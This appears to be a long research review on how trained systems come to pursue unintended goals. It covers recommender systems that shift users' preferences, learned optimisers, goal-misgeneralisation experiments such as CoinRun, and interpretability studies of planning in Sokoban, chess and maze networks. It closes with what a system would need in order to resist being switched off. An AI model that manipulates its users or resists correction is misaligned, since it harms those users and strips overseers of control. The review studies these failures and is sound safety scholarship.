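Many platforms have moved towards training on long-term engagement, often by reinforcement learning, which makes the incentive more direct. In an invented example, a user has a 0.6 chance of clicking on a cookery post and a 0.5 chance of clicking on a political one, and each political post shown raises the chance for politics by 0.1, up to a maximum of 1. A ranker that maximises the next click always shows cookery and gets an average of 6 clicks from ten posts. One that maximises total clicks over the ten posts always shows politics and averages 8.5. The second ranker turns someone who preferred cookery into someone who clicks on every political post, though changing the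 user is not part of its objective.

Simulations support this. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) describes a Q-learning recommender that learned to shift its simulated users' preferences. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues found in simulation that a reinforcement-learning recommender drove users' preferences towards a single point, and that a short-sighted one did the same to a lesser degree. They proposed predicting such shifts before a recommender's release, using a model of users trained on past behaviour, and penalised shifts that differed from how preferences would drift under random recommendations. By their measure, the reinforcement-learning system did 35% worse than the short-sighted one, which did 40% worse than a system trained with the penalty. Carroll and colleagues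 also wrote that nobody had yet measured how much such manipulation happens in practice.

There is now good evidence that real feeds can change their users. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Among the 1,206 who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one became more engaged and moved towards conservative positions on policy and current events, by 0.12 SD on a combined index. For example, 25% of them called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who did not switch. Party loyalty and hostility between the parties did not change detectably.

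A more targeted change did affect hostility. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) re-ranked the feeds of 1,256 X users for ten days to show more or fewer posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or animosity towards the other party. This influenced how users felt about the other party, and seeing more such posts immediately made them sadder and angrier.

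These experiments show that rankings affect people, but they did not test whether training favoured those effects because the changed users were easier to predict or clicked more. A ranker could shift opinions as a side effect of picking posts that people will click on today. So far, the evidence that training can favour systems that change people comes from simulations.

### Whether to call it the system's goal

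Hadshar defines specification gaming in terms of goals that a system learns from its designers but that differ from what they intended. People also naturally say that the boat wanted points, or that a feed wants its readers angry. These descriptions are true in the weak sense of "goal", but in that sense, saying that the boat has the goal of earning points means only that its behaviour earns them.

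Knowing that the program represented a goal would help us predict its behavior in new situations. The boat's circling could come from a represented goal of scoring points or from a learned habit. If someone removed the targets from its loop, a program with the goal should look for targets elsewhere without further training, while one with only the habit would keep circling in empty water.

It would be misleading to say that Krueger and colleagues' two-number predictor has a goal, because it consists of only two guesses and cannot store an aim. Its behaviour looks far-sighted because it produces a larger error now and a smaller total error later, but this pattern came from the process that determined which copies survived. If the rule were reversed, so that only a guess below −0.5 for B stopped A varying, a system that aimed to make its world more predictable would switch to a low guess once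 it could tell that the rule had changed. The predictor would keep guessing high until more training changed its guess.

Krueger and colleagues describe systems in terms of incentives rather than goals. An incentive is present if some behaviour would raise the score, revealed if a given learning method would find that behaviour with enough capacity and training, and pursued if the system behaves that way. On this account, engineers can change a system's behaviour by changing how it learns, without changing how it is scored, a possibility that talk of the system's goal tends to hide.

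The word "goal" is easier to justify for more flexible systems. Listing every incentive would be a poor way to predict what a strong chess program will do, and the same may be true of a language model told to win at chess and given access to the computer running the game. The word also suggests that a system will resist correction, which Maier and colleagues expect of increasingly autonomous general-purpose systems. That suggestion is wrong for a feed ranker, because engineers can reduce the weight on replies whenever they like, and a program that only scores posts has no output that could stop them.

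Correcting the ranker may not undo its effects. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, switching people from the ranked feed to the chronological one did not measurably move their opinions back. The ranked feed had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following these activists after switching.

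## How can training produce a goal that nobody wrote?

The boat in CoastRunners earned a high score by doing the wrong thing. At grade 2, the score may be right, but the system learns to pursue something else that coincided with a high score during training. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues argued from theory that training could produce a network that searches for actions that score well on its own objective. Later researchers looked instead for systems that competently pursue the wrong target once their surroundings change, regardless of what goes on inside the network. They have demonstrated this behaviour many times, but it does not show that a network has learned to search.

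### When training would favour a system that searches

A network can do well at a task by storing good responses that training worked out in advance, or by searching for a response when it needs one. Hubinger and colleagues compared the two with a small model. They measured optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Training has P bits to spend. It spends f(x) of them on building a network that can do x bits of searching for itself, and the rest on tuning stored responses. If the network will meet N situations that each need a completely different response, the tuning has to be divided among them, while the network can devote all of its searching to the situation in front of it. Each situation then receives a total of

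(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 and each bit of search takes 20 bits to build. With 10 situations, a network that only stores responses gets 100 bits for each, while one that uses 200 bits to build 10 bits of search gets 80 + 10 = 90. With 1,000 situations, the first network gets 1 bit for each and the second gets 0.8 + 10 = 10.8. With these invented numbers, the two networks do equally well at 20 situations. Hubinger and colleagues called this a toy model with questionable assumptions. Real situations overlap, for instance, so a response stored for one will often suit another.

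The model implies that training is unlikely to produce a learned optimiser for a simple, repetitive task, because adding a search would not improve performance. Tic-tac-toe is one example, since a few simple rules are enough to play it perfectly. A machine that welds the same joint all day is in a similar position, so sceptics are probably right to doubt that it will form aims of its own.

A narrow task can still be complex. Chess is a single task, but it has far too many positions to store a response to each. Hubinger and colleagues thought that a network trained to play chess well, with no search built in, would plausibly have to learn something like a search. Researchers have since reported signs of planning inside some single-task networks. AlphaZero's programmers built in a search, so its network would benefit less from learning one.

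Even a task that never varies could sometimes favour search. A network trained on one very long maze could store every turn, or a general method for finding a way through mazes, which may take much less space to describe. If training strongly favours short descriptions, the network might learn the general method even though it has only seen one maze.

Search is also more likely in a large network, and in one that can save and reuse intermediate results. It is less likely if training penalises long computations, because stored responses are quicker. Gradient descent may also fail to find a useful search algorithm, because it proceeds by small improvements and part of a search algorithm may not improve performance. Hubinger and colleagues added that predicting people could encourage search, because people pursue goals and a system that models how they do so might reuse the same mechanism. One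 precaution they suggested was to build many systems with restricted tasks instead of a single general one.

### Why its objective could be the wrong one

Training selects networks by their outputs. If a network contains an objective, training doesn't compare it with the one the designers wrote, so any objective that leads to good outputs in training will pass. Hubinger and colleagues imagined a cleaning robot that values sweeping dusty floors. It cleans well in training, but if it later finds a way to scatter the dust again, it will do so to have more to sweep. Another robot values having dust in its vacuum cleaner, so it would vacuum up the soil in a potted plant if it found one.

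A wrong objective can also be easier to learn or use than the written one. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet people care about food, company and avoiding pain. A child who cared only about passing on genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers the chance of having children twenty years later. Disliking pain takes much less thought. Hubinger and colleagues expected that a trained system might likewise become good at pursuing such substitutes first, and come to pursue the written objective only later, if at all. They used the comparison with evolution only as an illustration and did not expect it to hold up under close scrutiny.

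More careful data would not always help. Suppose the reward depends on a lamp, and the only way to turn the lamp on is to press a button ten seconds earlier. A system that values pressing the button and one that values light will both press the button as often as they can. The timing of the reward shows that it depends on the lamp, but training cannot use this to favor one system over the other because they behave identically.

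### The coin at the end of the level

Experiments with small game-playing networks in 2021 and 2022 made this problem concrete. They studied goal misgeneralisation, in which a system in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Unlike specification gaming, this behaviour earns a low score in the new situation, because the score still measures what the designers wanted.

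Suppose a game awards 10 points for reaching a coin, and all 1,000 training levels have the coin at the right-hand end. A policy of getting the coin and a policy of going right both earn 10,000 points, so the score does not distinguish them. If the designers move the coin in 20 of the levels to places where a player heading right will miss it, the intended policy of getting the coin still earns 10,000 points, while going right earns 9,800, only 2% less.

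Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran this experiment with CoinRun, a game in which a character starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They trained agents on 100,000 automatically generated levels, always with the coin at the right end, and then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents avoided obstacles as skilfully as before, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agents much better at going for it, and doing so in more levels helped further.

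Even the agents that had never seen a moved coin did not ignore it completely. The researchers calculated how often an agent that could not see the coin would miss it, and the real agents missed it slightly less often. "Go right" therefore describes most of what they had learned, but perhaps not all of it.

An agent that had learned to go to the wall at the end would have behaved the same way as one that had learned to go right, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable to distinguish the two. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. However, the part of the network that estimated future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall, where the coin used to be. One round of training had therefore produced two substitutes for the coin, moving right in the part that chose actions and being near the wall in the part that estimated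 reward.

In another of their games, agents collected keys and used them to open chests, and only opening chests earned reward. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although they needed only half of them. Some spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys they had already collected. Collecting keys, which was useful only for opening chests, had become a goal, at least in the weak sense.

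An agent's own success can also change its surroundings. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it. It could also pick up shields, each of which destroyed a monster on contact. Training games lasted 25 steps, and monsters were present for almost all of that time, so concentrating on shields was a good strategy. In 200-step games, the agent often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields, and so collected fewer apples than it could have. An agent trained on 100-step games, which included time after the monsters were gone, behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step games.

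Researchers had designed most of these games to produce the effect, but Shah and colleagues also found it in an agent that another team had built for a different purpose. That agent had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, and it learned by following a partner that visited them in that order. When the researchers substituted a partner that always used a wrong order, the agent still followed it, even though its inputs included the penalties it was collecting, and scored far worse than an agent moving at random.

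### How many exceptions does training need?

Exceptions in 2% of training levels helped a lot in CoinRun, but so small a share won't always be enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows why. Suppose each level is scored between 0 and 1, and α is the share of training levels where the intended goal and its substitute require different behavior. An agent that pursues the substitute perfectly loses at most 1 on each of these levels and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most α. Real training stops short of the best possible score. If it can stop at any score within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, it can produce an agent with the wrong goal. In the 1,000-level example, α is 0.02, so training that can stop at any score within 3% of the best could still produce an agent that just goes right.

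They tested this with a simulated mouse in a maze where the cheese was usually in the top left corner. They varied the share of levels with the cheese elsewhere from 0.001% to 10%. With ordinary training, the mouse kept heading for the corner until that share reached about 10%. In a second maze, the cheese was usually on a dish, and the mouse could learn to look for the dish instead. There, the mouse learned to look for the cheese when it was away from the dish in 1% of the levels.

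Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing training levels by the agent's regret instead of drawing them from a fixed mix. Regret is the gap between the agent's score on a level and the best possible score on that level. A second program, the adversary, searches for levels where regret is high and trains the agent on them. A mouse that always runs to the corner has high regret only when the cheese is somewhere else, so the adversary keeps choosing those levels. They proved that an agent whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum will score within ε of the best possible on any mix of the available levels, however rare the exceptions were in the original mix.

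In practice, all the regret-based methods tested worked in the corner maze when 1% of levels were exceptions, where ordinary training had failed. The most advanced one, which could also edit levels, worked in every game at every nonzero share of exceptions, but only when a separate algorithm supplied the best possible score on each level. When it estimated that score from past play, it did worse than ordinary training on a version of the keys-and-chests game. The method also assumes that somebody can generate levels that reveal the difference between the two goals and score them correctly. That assumption is reasonable for a maze, but much less so for a system whose designers have not thought of the situation in which the two goals diverge.

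Another approach is to read the policy before using it. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent that had to avoid lava and reach a target, with both always in the same places during training. Its policy was a decision tree, a branching series of tests that a person can follow. The tree showed that the agent had learned a route for that one layout and had not learned to look for the target. Reading the policy may be the simplest protection for a small, single-task system, but few of the networks that worry people can be written as a tree small enough to read.

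### Predicting which goal will form

When two goals fit the training, we can't predict from that alone which one the system will learn. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict it. They trained agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross, then trained most of them again with a different object. Finally, they put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

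The training did not require the agents to be consistent about such choices, but they largely were. The researchers gave each object a single score for each agent, and these scores correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the pairs they had held back. Shape usually mattered more than colour. The agents often kept their preferences from the first round through the second, even for features that were no longer related to the reward.

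Brown and Young explained much of this with a simple model. Each feature has a value, an object is worth the sum of its features' values, and training raises the value of the rewarded object until it reaches a fixed level. The more noticeable features get more of the increase. Suppose the fixed level is 5 and shape gets four times as much of any increase as colour:

| Training | Value of "cross" | Value of "red" | Value of "blue" |
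|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue cross only | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Red cross, then blue cross | 4.8 | 1 | 0.2 |

After the first round, a blue cross is already worth 4, so the second round needs to add only 1, and blue gets just 0.2 of that. The agent therefore prefers red to blue, even though its latest training rewarded only blue crosses. In the real experiments, too, an established preference for a shared feature hindered the formation of a new one.

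The full model also allows training on one feature to affect the value of another. It has 57 adjustable numbers shared by all 298 agents. After the researchers fitted it only to agents with one round of training, it could predict the choices of agents with two. But a version that ignored the order of the rounds did almost as well, so the effect of order was fairly small. The researchers also tested only one kind of network in one kind of maze, and results on shape and colour differ even between maze experiments. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, going by colour.

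### Do these systems have goals of their own?

Hadshar objected in a 2023 review that the evidence for goal misgeneralisation comes mostly from demonstrations, and that behaviour alone cannot prove that a system represents a goal. The researchers behind the demonstrations largely agree. Shah and colleagues wrote that many of their examples provide little evidence of how likely the effect is in practice, because the examples were designed to show it. Their definition requires only that a system be able to do the intended task in the new situation but behave in a way that fits some other goal. Langosco and colleagues stated that their work does not demonstrate learned optimisers.

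*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) sets a stricter standard. A policy has an internally represented goal if it represents outcomes its behaviour could bring about and chooses actions that it predicts will lead to the outcomes it favours. The paper is mainly concerned with goals that apply far beyond the training task. The CoinRun agent may well not meet this standard, since a habit of moving right and jumping over obstacles would explain its behaviour, including its passage through the wall. The agents that chased pictures of keys look even less like planners, because a system that understood what keys were for would have no reason to pursue pictures of them.

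So these experiments are good evidence of goals in the weak sense but poor evidence of represented goals. The difference doesn't matter much to a designer, because a habit can also lead a system competently to the wrong place, and the remedy in either case is to train on more varied levels. It does matter for grade 3, because a system with only a habit of running right has no reason to resist retraining.

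In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner disputed the common assumption that a system trained with rewards will come to want reward. In the usual methods, the training procedure uses reward to adjust the network, strengthening whatever computations led to the rewarded action. The network need never represent reward at all. Turner did not rule out that a system could learn to value reward, but he saw no strong reason to expect it by default.

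The agent that followed the wrong partner fits his account well, because it could observe its own reward and still did what earlier rewards had strengthened. His argument therefore counts against the fear that every trained system will try to seize control of its score. But if anything, it makes goal misgeneralisation less surprising, because it gives us no reason to expect training to copy the designers' objective into the network. His argument applies less directly to a program with a built-in search, such as AlphaZero.

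The third objection is to arguments that count possible goals. Hubinger and colleagues argued that if many objectives fit the training equally well and only one is right, most learned optimisers that do well in training will have a wrong one. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves only that training in an environment that cannot distinguish two goals may lead to goal misgeneralisation. Showing that it probably will requires an assumption about which of the possible goals training tends to find.

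In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued that counting possibilities cannot justify that assumption. They were responding to the claim that advanced AI will probably scheme against people because so many possible goals would lead it to, but the same reasoning applies here. A network that has learned to tell cats from dogs could label 20 new photographs in 2²⁰ ways, or about a million, and only one is entirely correct. If every way that fits the training data were equally likely, the network would have almost no chance of getting them all right. Trained networks often do very well on new photographs, so the possibilities cannot be equally likely.

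Defenders of counting can reasonably give more weight to the goals that training finds easily, but their predictions then depend on those weights, which only experiments can supply. When Langosco and colleagues repeated the CoinRun training from different random starting points, the agents consistently went right. Counting "get the coin" and "go right" as equally likely goals would have predicted that about half the agents would learn each.

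## What has been found inside networks trained on a single task?

An agent that runs to the right-hand end of every level may have a goal or only a habit, and its behaviour may not show which. Anyone with a copy of the trained network can also read its parameters and its activations, the numbers it computes for each input, but working out what these numbers represent is hard. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that attempts this, have found good evidence that some single-task networks plan, much less evidence that they have objectives of their own, and very little that such objectives differ from the intended ones.

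### Addition as rotation

One of the best-understood networks does only modular addition, in which counting starts again from zero at a fixed number, as the hours do on a clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained this small network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They used 113 as the fixed number, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network received each number as an arbitrary label, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4.

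Training used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon answered all the training pairs correctly but did badly on the rest, because it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it answered nearly all the other pairs correctly too.

By then it had learned to treat numbers as rotations. Suppose the cycle is 7 instead of 113 and the sum is 5 + 4, which gives 2. If the numbers 0 to 6 sit evenly around a circle, 5 is five-sevenths of a turn and 4 is four-sevenths. Together they make nine-sevenths, which ends at the same point as two-sevenths, the position of 2. The network represents each number by the sine and cosine of its angle, and combines them using identities taught in school trigonometry, such as:

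cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

To pick an answer, the network in effect turns back by the angle of each candidate and takes the cosine of the angle that remains. The cosine is 1 if nothing remains and lower otherwise. The network does this on several circles at once, going round them at different speeds, and adds up the results. With two speeds, the scores for 5 + 4 are:

| Candidate answer | Single speed | Double speed | Total |
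|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

The second speed widens the gap between the right answer and its neighbours. This matters more with 113 numbers, because the best wrong answer on any single circle would score 0.998. The real network used five speeds.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by ablation, removing part of a network's computation to see what it can no longer do. Accuracy fell to chance when they removed the five speeds, but performance improved slightly when they instead removed the other 95% of possible speeds.

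The rotation method is an abstraction in a strict sense, since it captures what all the sums have in common and works on pairs the network wasn't trained on. But nothing in it resembles a goal. The network scores every candidate and favours the highest, which sounds like the search in Hubinger and colleagues' definition of learned optimisers, but the scores only measure how well each candidate fits the sum. The network doesn't predict the consequences of giving one answer or another, and it has no further action to take.

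This network also shows that a mechanism can form before it affects behaviour. Nanda and colleagues found that the rotation method had been growing gradually before performance on unseen pairs suddenly improved. That improvement came as a penalty on large parameters removed the memorised answers.

Failing to find such a mechanism is weak evidence that there isn't one. Researchers had found no tidy structure in networks trained on modular multiplication until *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) showed that they had been analysing the numbers in a form suited to addition. The network turns multiplication into addition by using exponents. With a cycle of 7, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so adding the exponents gives their product, 3⁵, which is 5. Even for a single task such as modular addition, networks trained with different settings can learn different mechanisms, according to earlier work described in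 *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025).

### Plans for pushing boxes

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player walks around a small grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one careless move can make a level unsolvable. Researchers use the game to study planning because players need to look ahead to avoid such mistakes.

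The network they have studied most is recurrent, so it carries activations from one step to the next and can continue an unfinished calculation. Guez and colleagues introduced its design in 2019. The network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. Its training was model-free, which means it was not given a model of the game for predicting the results of its moves. It earned 1 point for putting a box on a target, lost 1 for taking a box off, earned 10 for finishing the level and lost 0.1 for every step.

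A network trained to play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, behaves as if it plans. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) raised its success rate by 4.7% by having it compute for six steps before its first move in a level. Without those steps, it often pushed a box onto a target too early and blocked the rest of the puzzle.

The original network also gained extra time to plan by walking in circles. It had no move for standing still, and early in a level it often circled without touching a box, losing 0.1 points per step. Its plans improved faster during these circles than at other times, and about 75% of the early circles disappeared when the researchers made it wait for six steps first. Versions trained with the option of standing still for a smaller penalty replaced many of the circles with waiting.

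Nobody programmed the network to circle, and circling helps it solve puzzles. Training may have strengthened circling in positions where acting immediately tended to fail, which the network could learn without representing time or its own need for it. This explanation is simpler than saying that the network had acquired an instrumental goal of gaining time to think.

#### Reading and changing the plans

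*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) sets three conditions for showing that the network was planning: it must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts.

Bush and colleagues looked for plans by training probes, which are small, simple programs that predict some fact from a network's activations. If a probe succeeds, the activations contain information about that fact. For each square, they trained one probe to predict the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and another to predict the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Both directions depended on moves the network had not yet made.

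A powerful probe might solve the puzzle itself instead of reading the network's solution. To guard against this, the researchers used probes with only 160 adjustable numbers and compared them with probes given the board but not the activations. The probes that read the activations did far better. Their predictions for the whole board usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

A network might contain such information without using it, so the researchers tested whether editing the activations changed the player's behavior. They built 400 levels, each with a short route and a long one. Half tested the player's own route, and half tested the route of a box. The edits marked the short route as unused and the start of the long one as part of the plan. When the researchers edited the last of the three layers, the player took the long route in 98.8% of the levels that tested its own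 route, and pushed the box along the long route in 80.6% of the levels that tested a box's. With random edits of similar size, the figures were 27.8% and 4.1%.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested similar edits on much harder puzzles. Their probe could predict over 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance. Editing the plan changed a box's direction as intended in 49.3% of cases. The edits seemed to fail when they would have sent a box somewhere it would be hard to move it from. When the researchers stopped editing, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it.

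#### How the network builds a plan

In the examples that Bush and colleagues examined, the network seemed to search from both ends, extending several routes at a time forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. This method, called bidirectional search, can save a lot of work. In a hypothetical puzzle with three options at every step and a ten-step solution, searching forward alone means covering 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences, while two five-step searches, one from each end, cover 2 × 3⁵ = 486.

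It was less clear whether the network compared plans. Bush and colleagues found cases in which the network began with an obvious route, dropped it when it proved impossible, and built another. But Taufeeque and colleagues could not find any place where the network stored each plan's value. They concluded in 2024, with low confidence, that the network did not choose among plans by comparing their values.

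Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later traced the process to the network's parameters in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They examined all 96 of the network's channels, which are grids of activations with one value per square, and found that 59 store future moves. A high value in a "right" channel, for instance, means that a box on that square will go right.

When a box stands several squares to the left of a target, the network first marks "right" on squares near the box and near the target. Each further round of computation extends both marks by a square or more until they meet. A wall produces a negative value in the channel. This value spreads back along the route and erases its last few steps, so that an alternative can replace it. If two routes leave the box in different directions, their channels suppress each other and only the stronger one stays active. When the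 researchers cut the connections that cause this suppression, both routes stayed active.

Ablation supported Taufeeque and colleagues' interpretation. They repeatedly cleared what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps, leaving the network to rebuild it from the current picture of the board. This reduced the solve rate by 57.6%. Clearing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while clearing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%. Making the parameters that extend routes 1.4 times as strong enabled a network trained on 10 × 10 boards to solve a 40 × 40 level. The main features of the mechanism also appeared in four other networks trained from different random starting points.

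So although the network was trained without a built-in world model, it has learned part of one, since its parameters encode where a push will take a box and that walls block the way.

### Looking ahead in chess

The Sokoban network had to do all its own planning, but a network may learn to look ahead even inside a chess engine that has a built-in search.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network from Leela Chess Zero, a strong engine based on AlphaZero. They switched off the engine's search, so the network chose each move from a single pass over the position. It still had a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. The researchers tested it on about 22,500 puzzles that it could solve but a weaker version could not, since these were more likely to require looking ahead.

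In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. A player who finds the knight move by looking ahead must have considered the rook move too. The network keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so Jenner and colleagues could test whether the activations for h4 affected the network's choice of the knight move.

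The researchers used activation patching, which involves running a network on two inputs that differ in one important detail, then copying some of the activations from the second run into the first. If the output changes, those activations carried information that the network was using. Here the second input was the same chess position with a small change, such as a missing piece, that made the winning move a poor choice. The researchers chose changes that the weaker network mostly ignored, to avoid picking up simple rules of thumb.

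Across the puzzles, patching the square of the player's follow-up move typically reduced the odds of the correct first move enough to turn a 50% probability into 13%. Apart from the altered square and the first move's destination, the most influential other square had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%.

Jenner and colleagues also found a component that carries information from the follow-up move's square back to the first move's. A single number inside it controls this transfer, and in more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting it to zero was enough to reduce a 50% probability to 18% or less. A probe could predict the follow-up move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

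Planning involves comparing alternatives as well as looking ahead along one line of play. Jenner and colleagues did not test for comparison, but Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, did so using 609 puzzles with two roughly equal solutions. Patching the square of the follow-up move in one solution often made the network more likely to choose the other, which suggests that it was comparing the two.

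Cruz also found signs that the network looks as far as seven moves ahead, counting both players' moves, though the information was faint at that distance. Some components seemed to handle both nearer and more distant moves. But Cruz could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching. The evidence for planning is stronger in Sokoban, where researchers have traced how the network builds a route and abandons it.

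#### When habit overrides look-ahead

A network can find the right move internally and still not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, fed activations from Leela's intermediate layers directly into its final output step to see which move it would have played at each stage. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, an intermediate layer gave the winning move but the full network played a different one. Look-ahead seemed to be working normally in these puzzles, because the same patching, ablation and probing tests gave results similar to those in puzzles the network solved.

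The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play. When they edited the activations in a late layer to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had been getting wrong. On a more general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same edit gained 519 solutions and lost 129.

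Nobody programmed this preference into the network, and a badly chosen score does not explain it. Leela's network is trained to match the results of a search, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the puzzles, it gave the winning move 93.1% of the weight on average. They concluded that the preference probably made sense in ordinary games and carried over to rare positions where it was wrong.

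This resembles goal misgeneralisation, although a bias towards quiet moves may be only a habit. As in CoinRun, different parts of the network gave conflicting results. In 97.0% of the failures, the part of Leela that estimates the game's result rated the position after the winning move higher than the position after the move Leela played. Anyone who read only that estimate, or only the look-ahead, would have predicted the wrong move.

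### Redirecting a network towards cheese

The studies of Sokoban and chess looked for plans. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, came closer to finding a goal. They studied a network that moves through a maze towards cheese, and identified eleven channels that track the cheese's location. By editing the activations in these channels, they could steer the network towards a square they chose without moving the cheese.

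The researchers measured success by path probability, the likelihood that the network follows the path to the chosen square. In 13 × 13 mazes, it averaged 0.647 across all squares when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either edit, so the network must have had other ways of tracking the cheese that they had not found.

This is the closest any of these studies comes to locating a goal, because the edit changes where the network goes without retraining it. But the edit may change the network's information about where the cheese is rather than its goal. To show a change of goal, researchers would have to make the network head for something else, such as the exit, while its information about the cheese stayed correct.

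### Planning is not the same as having the wrong objective

A network can plan without having an objective of its own that anyone can identify, and it can have an objective that matches the intended one. The evidence differs for each of these claims:

| Network | Planning | Internal objective | Objective that differs from the intended one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | None found | None found | None found |
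| Sokoban | Strong evidence | Likely, but hard to separate from the planning method | A small difference in how it treats the length of a route |
| Leela | Good evidence of look-ahead, some of comparing alternatives | Not established | A misplaced preference for safe play, which may be a habit |
| Maze | Not established | Partly located, in channels that track the cheese | The located part concerns the intended target |

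In 2025 Taufeeque and colleagues made the strongest claim, arguing that their Sokoban-playing network is a learned optimiser whose internal objective differs, harmlessly, from the training reward. The training reward takes off 0.1 points for each step, so a 14-step route loses 0.4 points more than a 10-step one. The path channels do not record this penalty, but the network usually takes the shorter route because that route's two ends meet sooner. The researchers used this knowledge to make the network take the longer of two routes.

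The researchers' case for calling the Sokoban network a learned optimiser is reasonable, since the network builds possible routes, discards those that fail and selects among the rest. Its objective is harder to locate. Samuel could have reversed his checkers program's goal by changing one sign, but the Sokoban network's preference for boxes on targets seems to lie partly in how it starts routes from targets, so its goal is hard to separate from its method.

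The difference over route length is weak evidence of a conflicting objective. The network mostly solves puzzles in few steps, as its designers wanted, and it may have learned a way of favouring short routes that takes little computation but occasionally goes wrong.

All the plans that researchers have found in these networks are about the game. The Sokoban plans concern the movements of the player and the boxes, and the chess plans concern pieces and squares. Taufeeque and colleagues could not label 21 of the Sokoban network's 96 channels, so they cannot say exactly what those contain. But the network's only input is a picture of the level, and it could not learn from that picture that researchers exist.

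After researchers stopped editing the network's activations, it returned to a better plan. The 2024 study's explanation is that this happened because the edits changed only one square at a time, and activations elsewhere still pointed to the original route. To someone who saw only the network's behavior, the return might look like resistance to correction, the most serious grade of conflict.

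## What must a system be able to represent before it could oppose its designers?

Unlike the Sokoban network, a system that really resisted correction would need some way to connect its goal with people's ability to interfere. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) contrasts such a system with a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but does not work against the people cleaning it up.

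### Concepts, actions and a goal

To resist being turned off for the sake of its chess, Omohundro's robot would need:

- concepts of itself, of the people in charge of it and of being stopped, or at least something that lets it predict what these lead to;
- an action that affects whether those people can stop it;
- a goal that reaches beyond the moves of the game, so that being stopped counts as a loss.

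AlphaZero has none of these. Other systems might have one without the rest. A program that labels photographs of offices may represent people and switches, but it can only output labels. A factory robot might be able to pull out its own power cable without being able to represent what would happen next.

Carlsmith divides the requirements differently, into what he calls agentic planning and strategic awareness. A system does agentic planning if it makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world. It has strategic awareness if those models are broad and accurate enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the physical world. A system with both could work out, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off, and would use the answer in its planning.

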